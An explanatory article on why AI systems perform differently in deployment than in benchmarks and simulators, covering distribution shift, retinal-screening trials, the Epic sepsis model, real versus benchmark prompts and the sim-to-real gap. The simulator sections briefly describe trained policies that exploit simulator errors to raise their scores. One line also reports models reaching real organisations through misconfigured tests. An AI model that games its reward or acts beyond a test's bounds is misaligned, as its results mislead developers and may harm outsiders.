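# How real-world deployment differs from training and simulated environments for AI systems

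## What development, simulation and deployment are

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns inputs such as photographs, sensor readings or written questions into outputs such as diagnoses, text or actions. Most current systems use machine learning: developers feed examples to a model, a mathematical structure with many adjustable settings, and an automatic procedure changes the settings until the model's outputs fit the examples. Developers do this work before release, using data they have collected and tests they have chosen, often inside programs that imitate the place where the system will work. Other people then use the system in hospitals, on roads, in offices and at home. Its performance can change between development and use, and researchers in medicine, robotics and software have studied why.

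### The basic terms

Training data are the examples a model learns from. A system that reads medical images learns from images that doctors have labeled with a diagnosis, while a language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns mostly from text. Other systems learn by trial and error in a training environment, where they act and receive a score for the result. The score then guides adjustments to the model. The environment may be a game, a simulated road or a copy of a company's software with a task to complete.

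A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, consists of problems from real software projects, and a system solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. A simulator is a program that stands in for part of the world during training or testing. Some simulators compute how objects move and collide. Others imitate software, such as an airline's booking system, or people, such as an impatient customer played by a language model. One program can fill several of these roles. A driving simulator is a training environment while a model learns in it, and it becomes a benchmark when combined with a fixed list of routes and a scoring rule.

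The development setting consists of the data, simulators, tests and staff that a developer uses to train and evaluate a system before release. Deployment is the use of the system by its intended users for real purposes, with real consequences. A developer's employee who types invented questions into a chatbot has not deployed it. A trial in a working clinic is harder to classify because the patients and their illnesses are real, but the patients have agreed to join a study and specialists may check every output.

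### Why developers use stand-ins

Testing a system on stored data or in a simulator is much cheaper than trying each version on real users. Once doctors have graded a collection of images, for example, developers can use the same grades to score every later model. Simulators are also faster, since they can run many copies of a street at once and don't have to wait for nightfall or snow. Developers can repeat a test exactly, giving two versions of a model the same thousand images or the same simulated rainstorm, and so attribute a difference in scores to the models. These tests are also safe, because a simulated collision injures no one and misreading a stored image doesn't leave a patient untreated.

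Much of the convenience of stored datasets and simulators comes from leaving things out. A stored collection of images is convenient partly because somebody has already taken the photographs, sorted them and thrown away the bad ones. A simulator runs quickly because its developers modelled only the parts of the world they thought relevant. It is hard to tell whether they chose well without testing outside the simulator.

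### Where deployment can differ

The inputs may differ. Researchers call this problem distribution shift when the statistics of the data change. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of deployed eye-screening systems, describes an Australian study of a system trained on retinal images from a Chinese population. The system's specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, was lower for Aboriginal Australians than for other patients.

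The physical and software surroundings include lighting, cameras, network connections and the other programs a system exchanges data with. *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, gives the example of Devin, a coding agent (a system that writes and runs code over many steps) from Cognition. Devin had impressive SWE-bench results, but in hands-on trials it failed unexpectedly with some software tools and got stuck in slow, error-prone loops on complex problems. Chowdhury and Kumar run organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have a stake in the argument, and they present the case as an illustration, without measurements.

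Unlike users, the people who test a system usually know what information to give it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* covers research on a communication gap between chatbots and members of the public who ask them medical questions. Users are also surrounded by an institution, such as a clinic or a company, whose staffing, rules and appointment schedule determine who receives an output and whether anyone can act on it.

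Success may also mean something different in deployment. A benchmark for medical images measures correct diagnoses, while a health ministry wants fewer people to go blind, at a cost it can afford. In 2020, the rules for medical AI in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

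Deployment goes on for years, while a test happens at one time. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* warns that the patient population or the surroundings may change after launch and affect performance in unexpected ways. The developer may also update the system itself.

A test score therefore supports a claim about deployment only if these parts match between the test and the place of use, or if someone knows that the remaining differences do not matter. The second condition is more important in practice because no test matches its target in every respect. For example, a change of camera does not matter if earlier trials found the same accuracy with the new camera. Without such knowledge, the system may do worse in use than in the test, or just as well. According to the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report lists material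 differences between test environments and the real world as one reason why evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes a system to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. A small model in the clinic makes a first decision and forwards only some images to a larger model elsewhere, which should help where connections are poor. The test used APTOS 2019, a public collection of labelled retinal photographs that does not come from a low-connectivity setting. The paper therefore presents its figures for bandwidth, cost and delay as estimates and does not claim a benefit in real clinics. It also cites Google's earlier trial of a retinopathy system in Thailand,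 where connection failures interrupted results.

### Google's retinopathy system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 were retinal specialists, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Half of the ophthalmologists practised in Bangkok, and most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors typically work. Even so, the health ministry wanted to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes, and relied on nurses to photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to a specialist.

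*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses had eye images assessed before the AI arrived. They typically emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches that covered several weeks, and the ophthalmologist replied within one or two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and usually had an answer within days. MIT Technology Review reported that the process could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system could in principle deliver a result in less than 10 minutes.

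The system had also done well on Thai data. The 2019 study tested it on 25,326 stored images from the national screening programme, so the patients and many of the cameras resembled those in the clinics. But the test set contained only gradable images (those clear enough for a diagnosis), so the study could not measure how often the system would reject images taken in a clinic.

Over eight months, Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai to observe and interview nurses. The system rejected photographs below a certain quality to guard against wrong diagnoses. Nurses worked quickly and often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Beede and colleagues attribute the problem to the tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that a clinic with few resources can produce. Some nurses lost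 time retaking or editing photographs, and they were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease.

Slow internet connections also caused delays in several clinics, because the software had to upload each image to remote computers for analysis. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours. A test on stored images could not have recorded these delays because it involves no queue of patients.

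The study's protocol at first referred every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist, which could mean another clinic on another day, a long journey and lost wages. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed this rule during the study. Eye specialists then reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the model.

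The fieldwork also found benefits. Before the system arrived, nurses hoped to learn from it and to back up their readings with its results when doctors dismissed them ("They don't believe us," one said). Once it was in use, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

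A MediaPost headline that week, *Google Failed Healthcare Project Sends Developers Back To Drawing Board* (2020), called the project a failure. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues more carefully that the researchers should have studied the clinics' existing workflows before installing the system, since nurses and patients could have warned them of the trouble. Google's researchers could answer that they did the fieldwork alongside a supervised trial, before any wide release, to find such problems. Both points are fair. Visiting a clinic to find a dim screening room or a slow connection costs little and needs no trained model, but it was harder to learn in advance how nurses would respond to rejected pictures. The evidence consists of observations and interviews by the developer's own staff, which explain well how the delays arose but do not measure whether patients' health improved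 or suffered.

### What later studies of the system found

The system remained accurate in Thai clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, a period that overlaps with the fieldwork. For vision-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who read the same images as a safety check. Specificity was nearly equal, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, and ungradable images were one reason for referral. Together with the fieldwork, these results suggest that most of the trouble came from the photographs, the connection and the rule for rejected images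 rather than from the model's diagnoses.

The system was tested on a much larger scale in India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals had used it, under the name ARDA, to screen more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled screenings from January 2019 to July 2023 and had three US ophthalmologists grade each image. The final set held one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Among gradable photographs, sensitivity for severe or more advanced retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The system graded four of the severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so all of them were still referred. Of the patients with sight-threatening disease, a broader category that included swelling at the centre of the retina, 3.7% received no referral.

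Several of the study's authors worked for Google or its sister company Verily. The study also left out images on which the three graders could not agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Still, it meets the matching condition better than any earlier test of the system, because the photographs came from the same stream of patients to which the conclusion applies. Its results apply less well to Thailand, because the Indian sites belonged to a specialist eye hospital's network, took up to three photographs of each eye and, if all were ungradable, widened the pupil with drops and tried again.

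Rejected images remained common despite these measures. The system classed 20.9% of the sampled photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists classed 13.1% that way. Among patients over 60, the system classed about a third as ungradable. Cloudy lenses and small pupils, which no software can remove, caused some of the rejections, and the system's image-quality threshold caused others. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the threshold high so that the diagnostic model would receive good pictures, and that each institution could in principle adjust it.

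Companies choose how strictly their products screen out poor images. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compares two products from other companies on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 25.5% of the patients and gave them no result. RetCAD flagged the images of about 7% as unreliable but still gave a score for every patient with a photograph. A stricter threshold keeps difficult images from lowering the reported accuracy, which covers only the accepted images, but leaves the clinic to assess the patients whose images were rejected.

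Many published results do not show this problem. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, cites an earlier survey in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their reported outcomes. The review itself examines whether referred patients go to their appointments, which is closer to what a health ministry wants to know, and finds that AI screening raises attendance. According to the review, the pooled studies lacked data on ungradable images, so nobody knows how many patients dropped out of those programmes after the software could not read their photographs.

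## Inputs that differ from the training and test data

Google had tested its system on gradable images, which differed from the photographs that Thai nurses took in poor light. The type of difference determines whether a developer can correct a test score for it, and what data the correction requires.

Statisticians describe a setting by its joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input x and label y. An input might be a photograph, and its label is the correct answer for that input, such as "diseased". A test score is an average over the test set's joint distribution, so it may poorly predict performance in a setting with a different distribution.

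### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x | y) is how often each input occurs among those with a given label.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A clinic may start to see older patients with cloudier lenses, although any given photograph still supports the same diagnosis. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. The disease may be rarer in a new town, while diseased eyes look the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. If a health ministry revises its referral criteria, the correct answer for the same photograph can change. Moving a system to another hospital can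 cause all three shifts at once.

Developers can correct for covariate shift and label shift by importance weighting, which counts some test examples more than others. If P is the test distribution and Q is the live one, each example gets the weight Q(x)/P(x) under covariate shift and Q(y)/P(y) under label shift. Under covariate shift, for example, an input that is three times as common in use as in the test set counts three times. Developers can also use these weights in training. Weighting does not help with inputs that are missing from the test set, because there is nothing to weight, or with concept shift, where the old labels are wrong for the new setting and someone has to supply new ones.

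### Two worked examples

Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. The test set is 80% easy and 20% hard, so the system scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Users in deployment send 40% easy and 60% hard requests, so the success rate falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%. The whole 18-point drop comes from the different mix of requests, because the system's success rate on each kind is unchanged.

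A developer who knows the live mix can compute the lower figure without new labels by giving each easy test example a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each hard one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. In a test of 1,000 requests, the 760 successes on easy requests then count as 380 and the 100 successes on hard requests count as 300, for a total of 680, or 68%. The weighted score is less precise because it depends heavily on only 200 hard examples. By a standard approximation, it is about as precise as an unweighted score from 500 requests. The developer must also assume that live hard requests resemble those in the test. If they are harder, 68% is too high.

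The other example is a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its users want to know its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct. If 30% of 1,000 people have the condition, the detector finds 270 of the 300 cases and raises 35 false alarms among the other 700 people, so about 89% of its alarms are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, it finds 18 of 20 cases and raises 49 false alarms among the other 980 people, so only 27% of its alarms are correct, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Developers often include a higher share of positive cases in a test set than a clinic would see, because they need enough of them to measure sensitivity. The positive predictive value is then higher on the test set than it will be in use.

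This is label shift, and the detector's output can be used to estimate the new prevalence. If the detector flags 10% of live cases, the prevalence p must satisfy 0.10 = 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives about 6%. The calculation is valid only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and the Australian study of retinal screening showed that they don't always.

### Why unlabelled live data are not enough

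Live inputs arrive by themselves once a system is in use, while labels take a doctor's or a reviewer's time. It would be convenient to judge a system from the inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no classifiers that shows how far this can go. Let h be any classifier in a family H, for example all possible settings of one neural network. The "source" is the setting that supplied the labelled data, and the "target" is the setting of use. Then:

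target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

An ordinary test measures the source error. The quantity ½d measures how much the source and target inputs differ for this family of classifiers. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Estimating it requires no labels, but an estimate from a finite sample needs a margin for chance, and for a large network the exact value cannot be computed in practice. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family could achieve.

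With a source error of 5%, a ½d of 10 points and a λ of 2 points, the target error is at most 17%, and it may be much lower.

Calculating λ requires labels from the target. Two hospitals could have identical patient records but doctors who disagree about the diagnosis in 12% of cases. In that case ½d is zero, but a classifier that makes no errors at one hospital is wrong about 12% of patients at the other. Nobody could detect the disagreement from the unlabelled records alone, so a developer must either assume that P(y | x) has stayed the same or check some labels. Checking 200 randomly chosen live cases is enough to estimate an error rate near 12% to within about 4.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

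### Models with equal scores that diverge in use

The term ½d is large when two classifiers agree on the source inputs and disagree on the target inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that ordinary training produces such classifiers. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Testing on that data cannot distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training.

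Underspecification differs from the problem of training data that reward the wrong pattern. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any well-fitted model would tend to use them. With underspecification, one training run may pick up a fragile pattern while a run that differs only in its random seed does not.

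D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and D separately. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 40% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

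The researchers also built 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye, using data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so each score used one variant from each such group, and the scores differed in which variants they used. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A developer could therefore have learned little from the British results about which score to use for other participants.

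Larger models behave in a similar way. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed all reached about 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a spread of 0.11 points. D'Amour and colleagues also ran stress tests, which probe a model under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. Such a test may compare results across subgroups of people, add noise to an image, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. Models with near-equal ordinary test scores differed on stress tests in every application they tried, including medical imaging and language processing. The experiments date from 2020 and do not show how large the effect is in current language models, but they give developers a reason to repeat the stress tests after each retraining, even if the ordinary score has not changed.

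### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

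*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's largely to different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores from after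 a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. On his account, the gap was largely a concept shift between the developer's label and the one that mattered to the hospital, and reweighting Epic's test patients would not have exposed it.

Later studies of the same version confirmed that its performance was poor on average and varied between sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results from 11 sites and obtained an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's range.

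The arrival of COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this increase reflects cancelled operations, which left sicker people in the wards, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so its unlabelled alert counts showed that something had changed but not whether the model had become worse.

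Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different algorithm and an option for each hospital to train the model on its own past patients. Correcting for concept shift requires labels from the place of use, and local training provides them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. All four systems had trained the new version locally, so the study cannot separate the effect of local training from that of the new algorithm.

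The researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, with these results:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Alert threshold (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

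MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and specificity had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. The thresholds also differ so widely that one hospital could not safely use another's.

Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded the sepsis cases that began in that gap, which made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all cases, depending on the site. This resembles the exclusion of ungradable photographs from retinal studies. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests that define sepsis in the data, in which case the system itself changed the data.

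Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this second problem by running the new version silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. They applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for federal quality reports, 0.89 under the research definition used in training, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. Because the patients and scores were identical, the labels alone account for the 0.09 spread. Timing had a larger effect in one comparison. The AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only predictions from before the first order for a lactic acid test, an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

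Hospitals have been slow to move to the newer model. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

### How real requests differ from benchmark prompts

For a language model, the input x is whatever a person types, and researchers learn what people type mainly from collections of conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes one such collection, WildChat, which holds one million conversations with ChatGPT. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people agreed to share these conversations in return for access through Hugging Face, a website for AI developers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) warns that these users were probably more interested in technology than the general public. The conversations are also more than two years old, so even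 this collection of real requests differs from what people ask today.

Requests from real users can be much longer than benchmark prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 prompts, with WildBench, whose 1,024 prompts come from real chats. MT-Bench prompts average 92 tokens (words or parts of words), and WildBench prompts average 499. A language model also rated the WildBench prompts somewhat harder, at 4.31 against 3.85 on a five-point scale. In ExpectBench, a benchmark of real conversations from *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), the opening request averages 366 tokens. The typical real request may be much shorter than these averages, because the conversations in WildBench and ExpectBench were selected and a few long pasted documents can raise an average.

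ExpectBench also records what users wanted from the answer, with about 2.9 expectations per conversation. For instance, a user may expect the model to correct a script that doesn't run. A benchmark that checks only the final answer uses a different label from the one the user would apply. This mismatch is another example of concept shift, and longer prompts would not fix it.

The conversations in ExpectBench span many languages, while other tests use only English. Scores on the English-only tests are not direct evidence of how a system handles requests in Thai or Portuguese, and importance weighting cannot correct for this because the tests contain no prompts in those languages to weight.

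Benchmark designers often remove ambiguity on purpose. *UTBoost* (2025) describes how OpenAI had 93 professional software developers check SWE-bench tasks for clear descriptions and suitable tests, then released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring programming skill, since a model should not lose points for misreading a vague description, but it doesn't test how the model handles the vague descriptions that users do write. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested 76 models on requests that call for a short reply. Some were minimal or ambiguous prompts, for which the best response was a brief clarifying question, but models tended to respond with unneeded text. The prompts were artificial, so the result does not show how often users encounter this.

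Even data from live users cover some subjects better than others. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) examines conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. The method breaks a model's internal activity into features, matches them to concepts and measures how well the data cover each concept. Step-by-step mathematics was among the best covered, while discussions of factual accuracy and requests that an assistant should refuse were among the worst covered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, performed especially badly on questions about password security. An average score over such data mostly reflects performance on the well-covered subjects.

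Scores can be much lower when a test imitates users' habits. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on tasks that require operating software tools over several turns for a user who behaves like a real one. None exceeded 15% accuracy. The researchers concluded from controlled experiments that the users' behaviour caused more trouble than the complexity of the tasks. The tasks were deliberately selected, and live traffic contains many simple requests, so the result is not an estimate of how often deployed assistants fail. Tests that use recorded conversations preserve more of the mix of requests found in live traffic.

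A model's accuracy can depend on how a question is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) varied the phrasing of questions in six benchmarks for more than twenty models and argues that an average score hides how dependable a model is. Suppose that model A always answers 80% of questions correctly, however they are phrased, and always fails the rest, while model B answers every question correctly for 80% of its phrasings. Both average 80%. If a user tries two independent phrasings of a question, model B has a 96% chance of being right at least once and a 64% chance of being right both times. For model A, both chances are 80%.

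Some of this sensitivity may come from training data that contain the benchmark itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) finds that models are more sensitive to surface changes where such contamination is greater, which suggests that they partly remember the original wording. If so, a rephrased question gives a better estimate of what users will get than the published one. Results may also depend on how a question reaches the model. Developers usually run benchmarks through an API, the connection that other programs use, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) argues that the results do not reliably carry over to the chat products that most people use.

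## Simulated worlds and tools compared with real ones

A fixed set of images or prompts can test a system that gives one answer at a time. A robot arm or a software agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so its developers need a test environment that responds to its actions. They usually build a simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in the simulator and how it performs in the setting the simulator represents. Part of the gap is ordinary distribution shift, but a simulator's errors can also build up over the steps of a task, and the system can learn to exploit them during training.

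### What simulators leave out

Physical simulators simplify physics. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists effects that the simulators of the time left out, including parts that bend, slack between gears, wear and the motion of fluids. Engineers can measure a real machine and tune the simulator to match it, but this is slow and error-prone, and tuning cannot add an effect that the simulator has no equation for.

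Simulators also tend to leave out delays. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing limits and delays as a separate source of error, alongside physics and sensing. A car moving at 50 metres per second travels 5 metres during a 0.1-second delay. Many simulators pause simulated time while the system computes, so they don't show this effect. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested several policies on a cheap robot arm. A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that turns what a system observes into its next action. In one of the policies tested, a language model wrote code to move the arm. Its attempts took a median of 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the fastest of the others, but the arm held still while the model computed, and the wait did not count towards the time limit. Such a wait is harmless only if the objects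 stay still, as they do when resting on a table.

Agents that operate software usually train in copies of websites, terminals and business systems. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that researchers have good methods for checking that such an environment works correctly but have done much less to check that it resembles the real system. A simulated tool typically answers at once and in the expected format. If a real payment service takes the money but fails to send a confirmation, an agent that tries again pays twice. Developers would not discover this problem in a simulator whose payments always return a confirmation. They can also undo mistakes in a simulator by resetting it, provided the test has no connection to real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, disclosed that misconfigured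 tests had let its models reach real organisations.

### How small errors build up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of encountering something the simulator does not model. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such encounter in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

Some developers simulate an environment by having a language model predict what a web page or terminal would return after each action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such models predicted the next state with about 99% accuracy in structured text worlds, so an error rate of 1% per step is realistic for a good simulator of text environments. Not every error affects the task. In practice, errors also tend to cluster on particular pages or tools, so some tasks will hit them repeatedly while others never do.

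The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), limits how far the simulated score of a policy can be from its real one. Let R(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, between 0 and 1, and let P(· | s, a) be the probabilities of the possible next states. A hat marks the simulator's versions. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ as much as one now, and V is the expected discounted total. Suppose the simulator's rewards are never wrong by more than ε_R, and the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities never add up to more than ε_P. Then, in the form given by *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), every policy π satisfies:

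|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · V_max / (2(1 − γ)), where V_max = 1 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ, 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The effect of errors in reward grows in proportion to that number, and the effect of errors in predicting the next state grows with its square. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a version of this result for tasks of fixed length, with a term that also grows with the square of the number of steps.

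With γ = 0.98, the effective horizon is about 50 steps and the highest possible discounted total is 50. If the rewards are exact and the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, ε_P is 0.02, because the misplaced 1% counts both where it is missing and where it is extra. The lemma then allows a gap of up to 24.5, almost half the possible total. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves the exact worst case and shows that the original lemma is a linear approximation to it. In this example, the probability that the simulated and real runs have diverged by step t is at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Discounting these probabilities and adding them up gives a maximum gap of 16.4, still about a third of the possible total.

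The lemma assumes that the simulator and the real setting have the same set of states, so an event that the simulator cannot represent, such as a power cut, has to count as a state to which the simulator wrongly assigns zero probability.

### Why training makes the gap wider

Choosing the policy with the best simulated score favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's error for each one follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or 16 percentage points, so the chosen policy will appear to succeed about 66% of the time when its real success rate is 50%.

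Training repeatedly adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated score, even when the gain comes from an error in the simulator. If simulated objects stick to a gripper at the lightest touch, training will produce a policy that barely touches them, and the robot will drop real objects.

A simulator's average error can rise during training even if nobody changes the simulator. A version of the lemma that *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002) helps to explain why. It averages the simulator's errors over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. An untrained policy may rarely visit the states where the simulator is wrong, so the average is small. Training then moves the policy towards any of those states where the simulator overestimates the reward, which raises the average. Developers who checked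 the simulator's accuracy before training therefore need to check it again with the trained policy.

### Domain randomisation

Tuning a simulator makes it match one real setting more closely. Domain randomisation instead trains the system on many different simulated settings, in the hope that the real one will look like another variation. If ξ stands for a complete set of simulator settings and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the developer draws them, training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average error L:

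minimise over θ: E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ L(θ, ξ) ]

For a policy that earns rewards, training maximises the average reward instead.

Tobin and colleagues used the method to train a neural network that finds an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator randomised the positions of the objects, the number of distracting objects (from 0 to 10), the lights, and the colours and patterns of every surface. It also moved the camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box and turned it slightly. None of this had to look realistic. Because the simulator set the object's position, each image came with a correct label, and nobody had to add one by hand. Training reduced the squared distance between the network's estimate and the true position.

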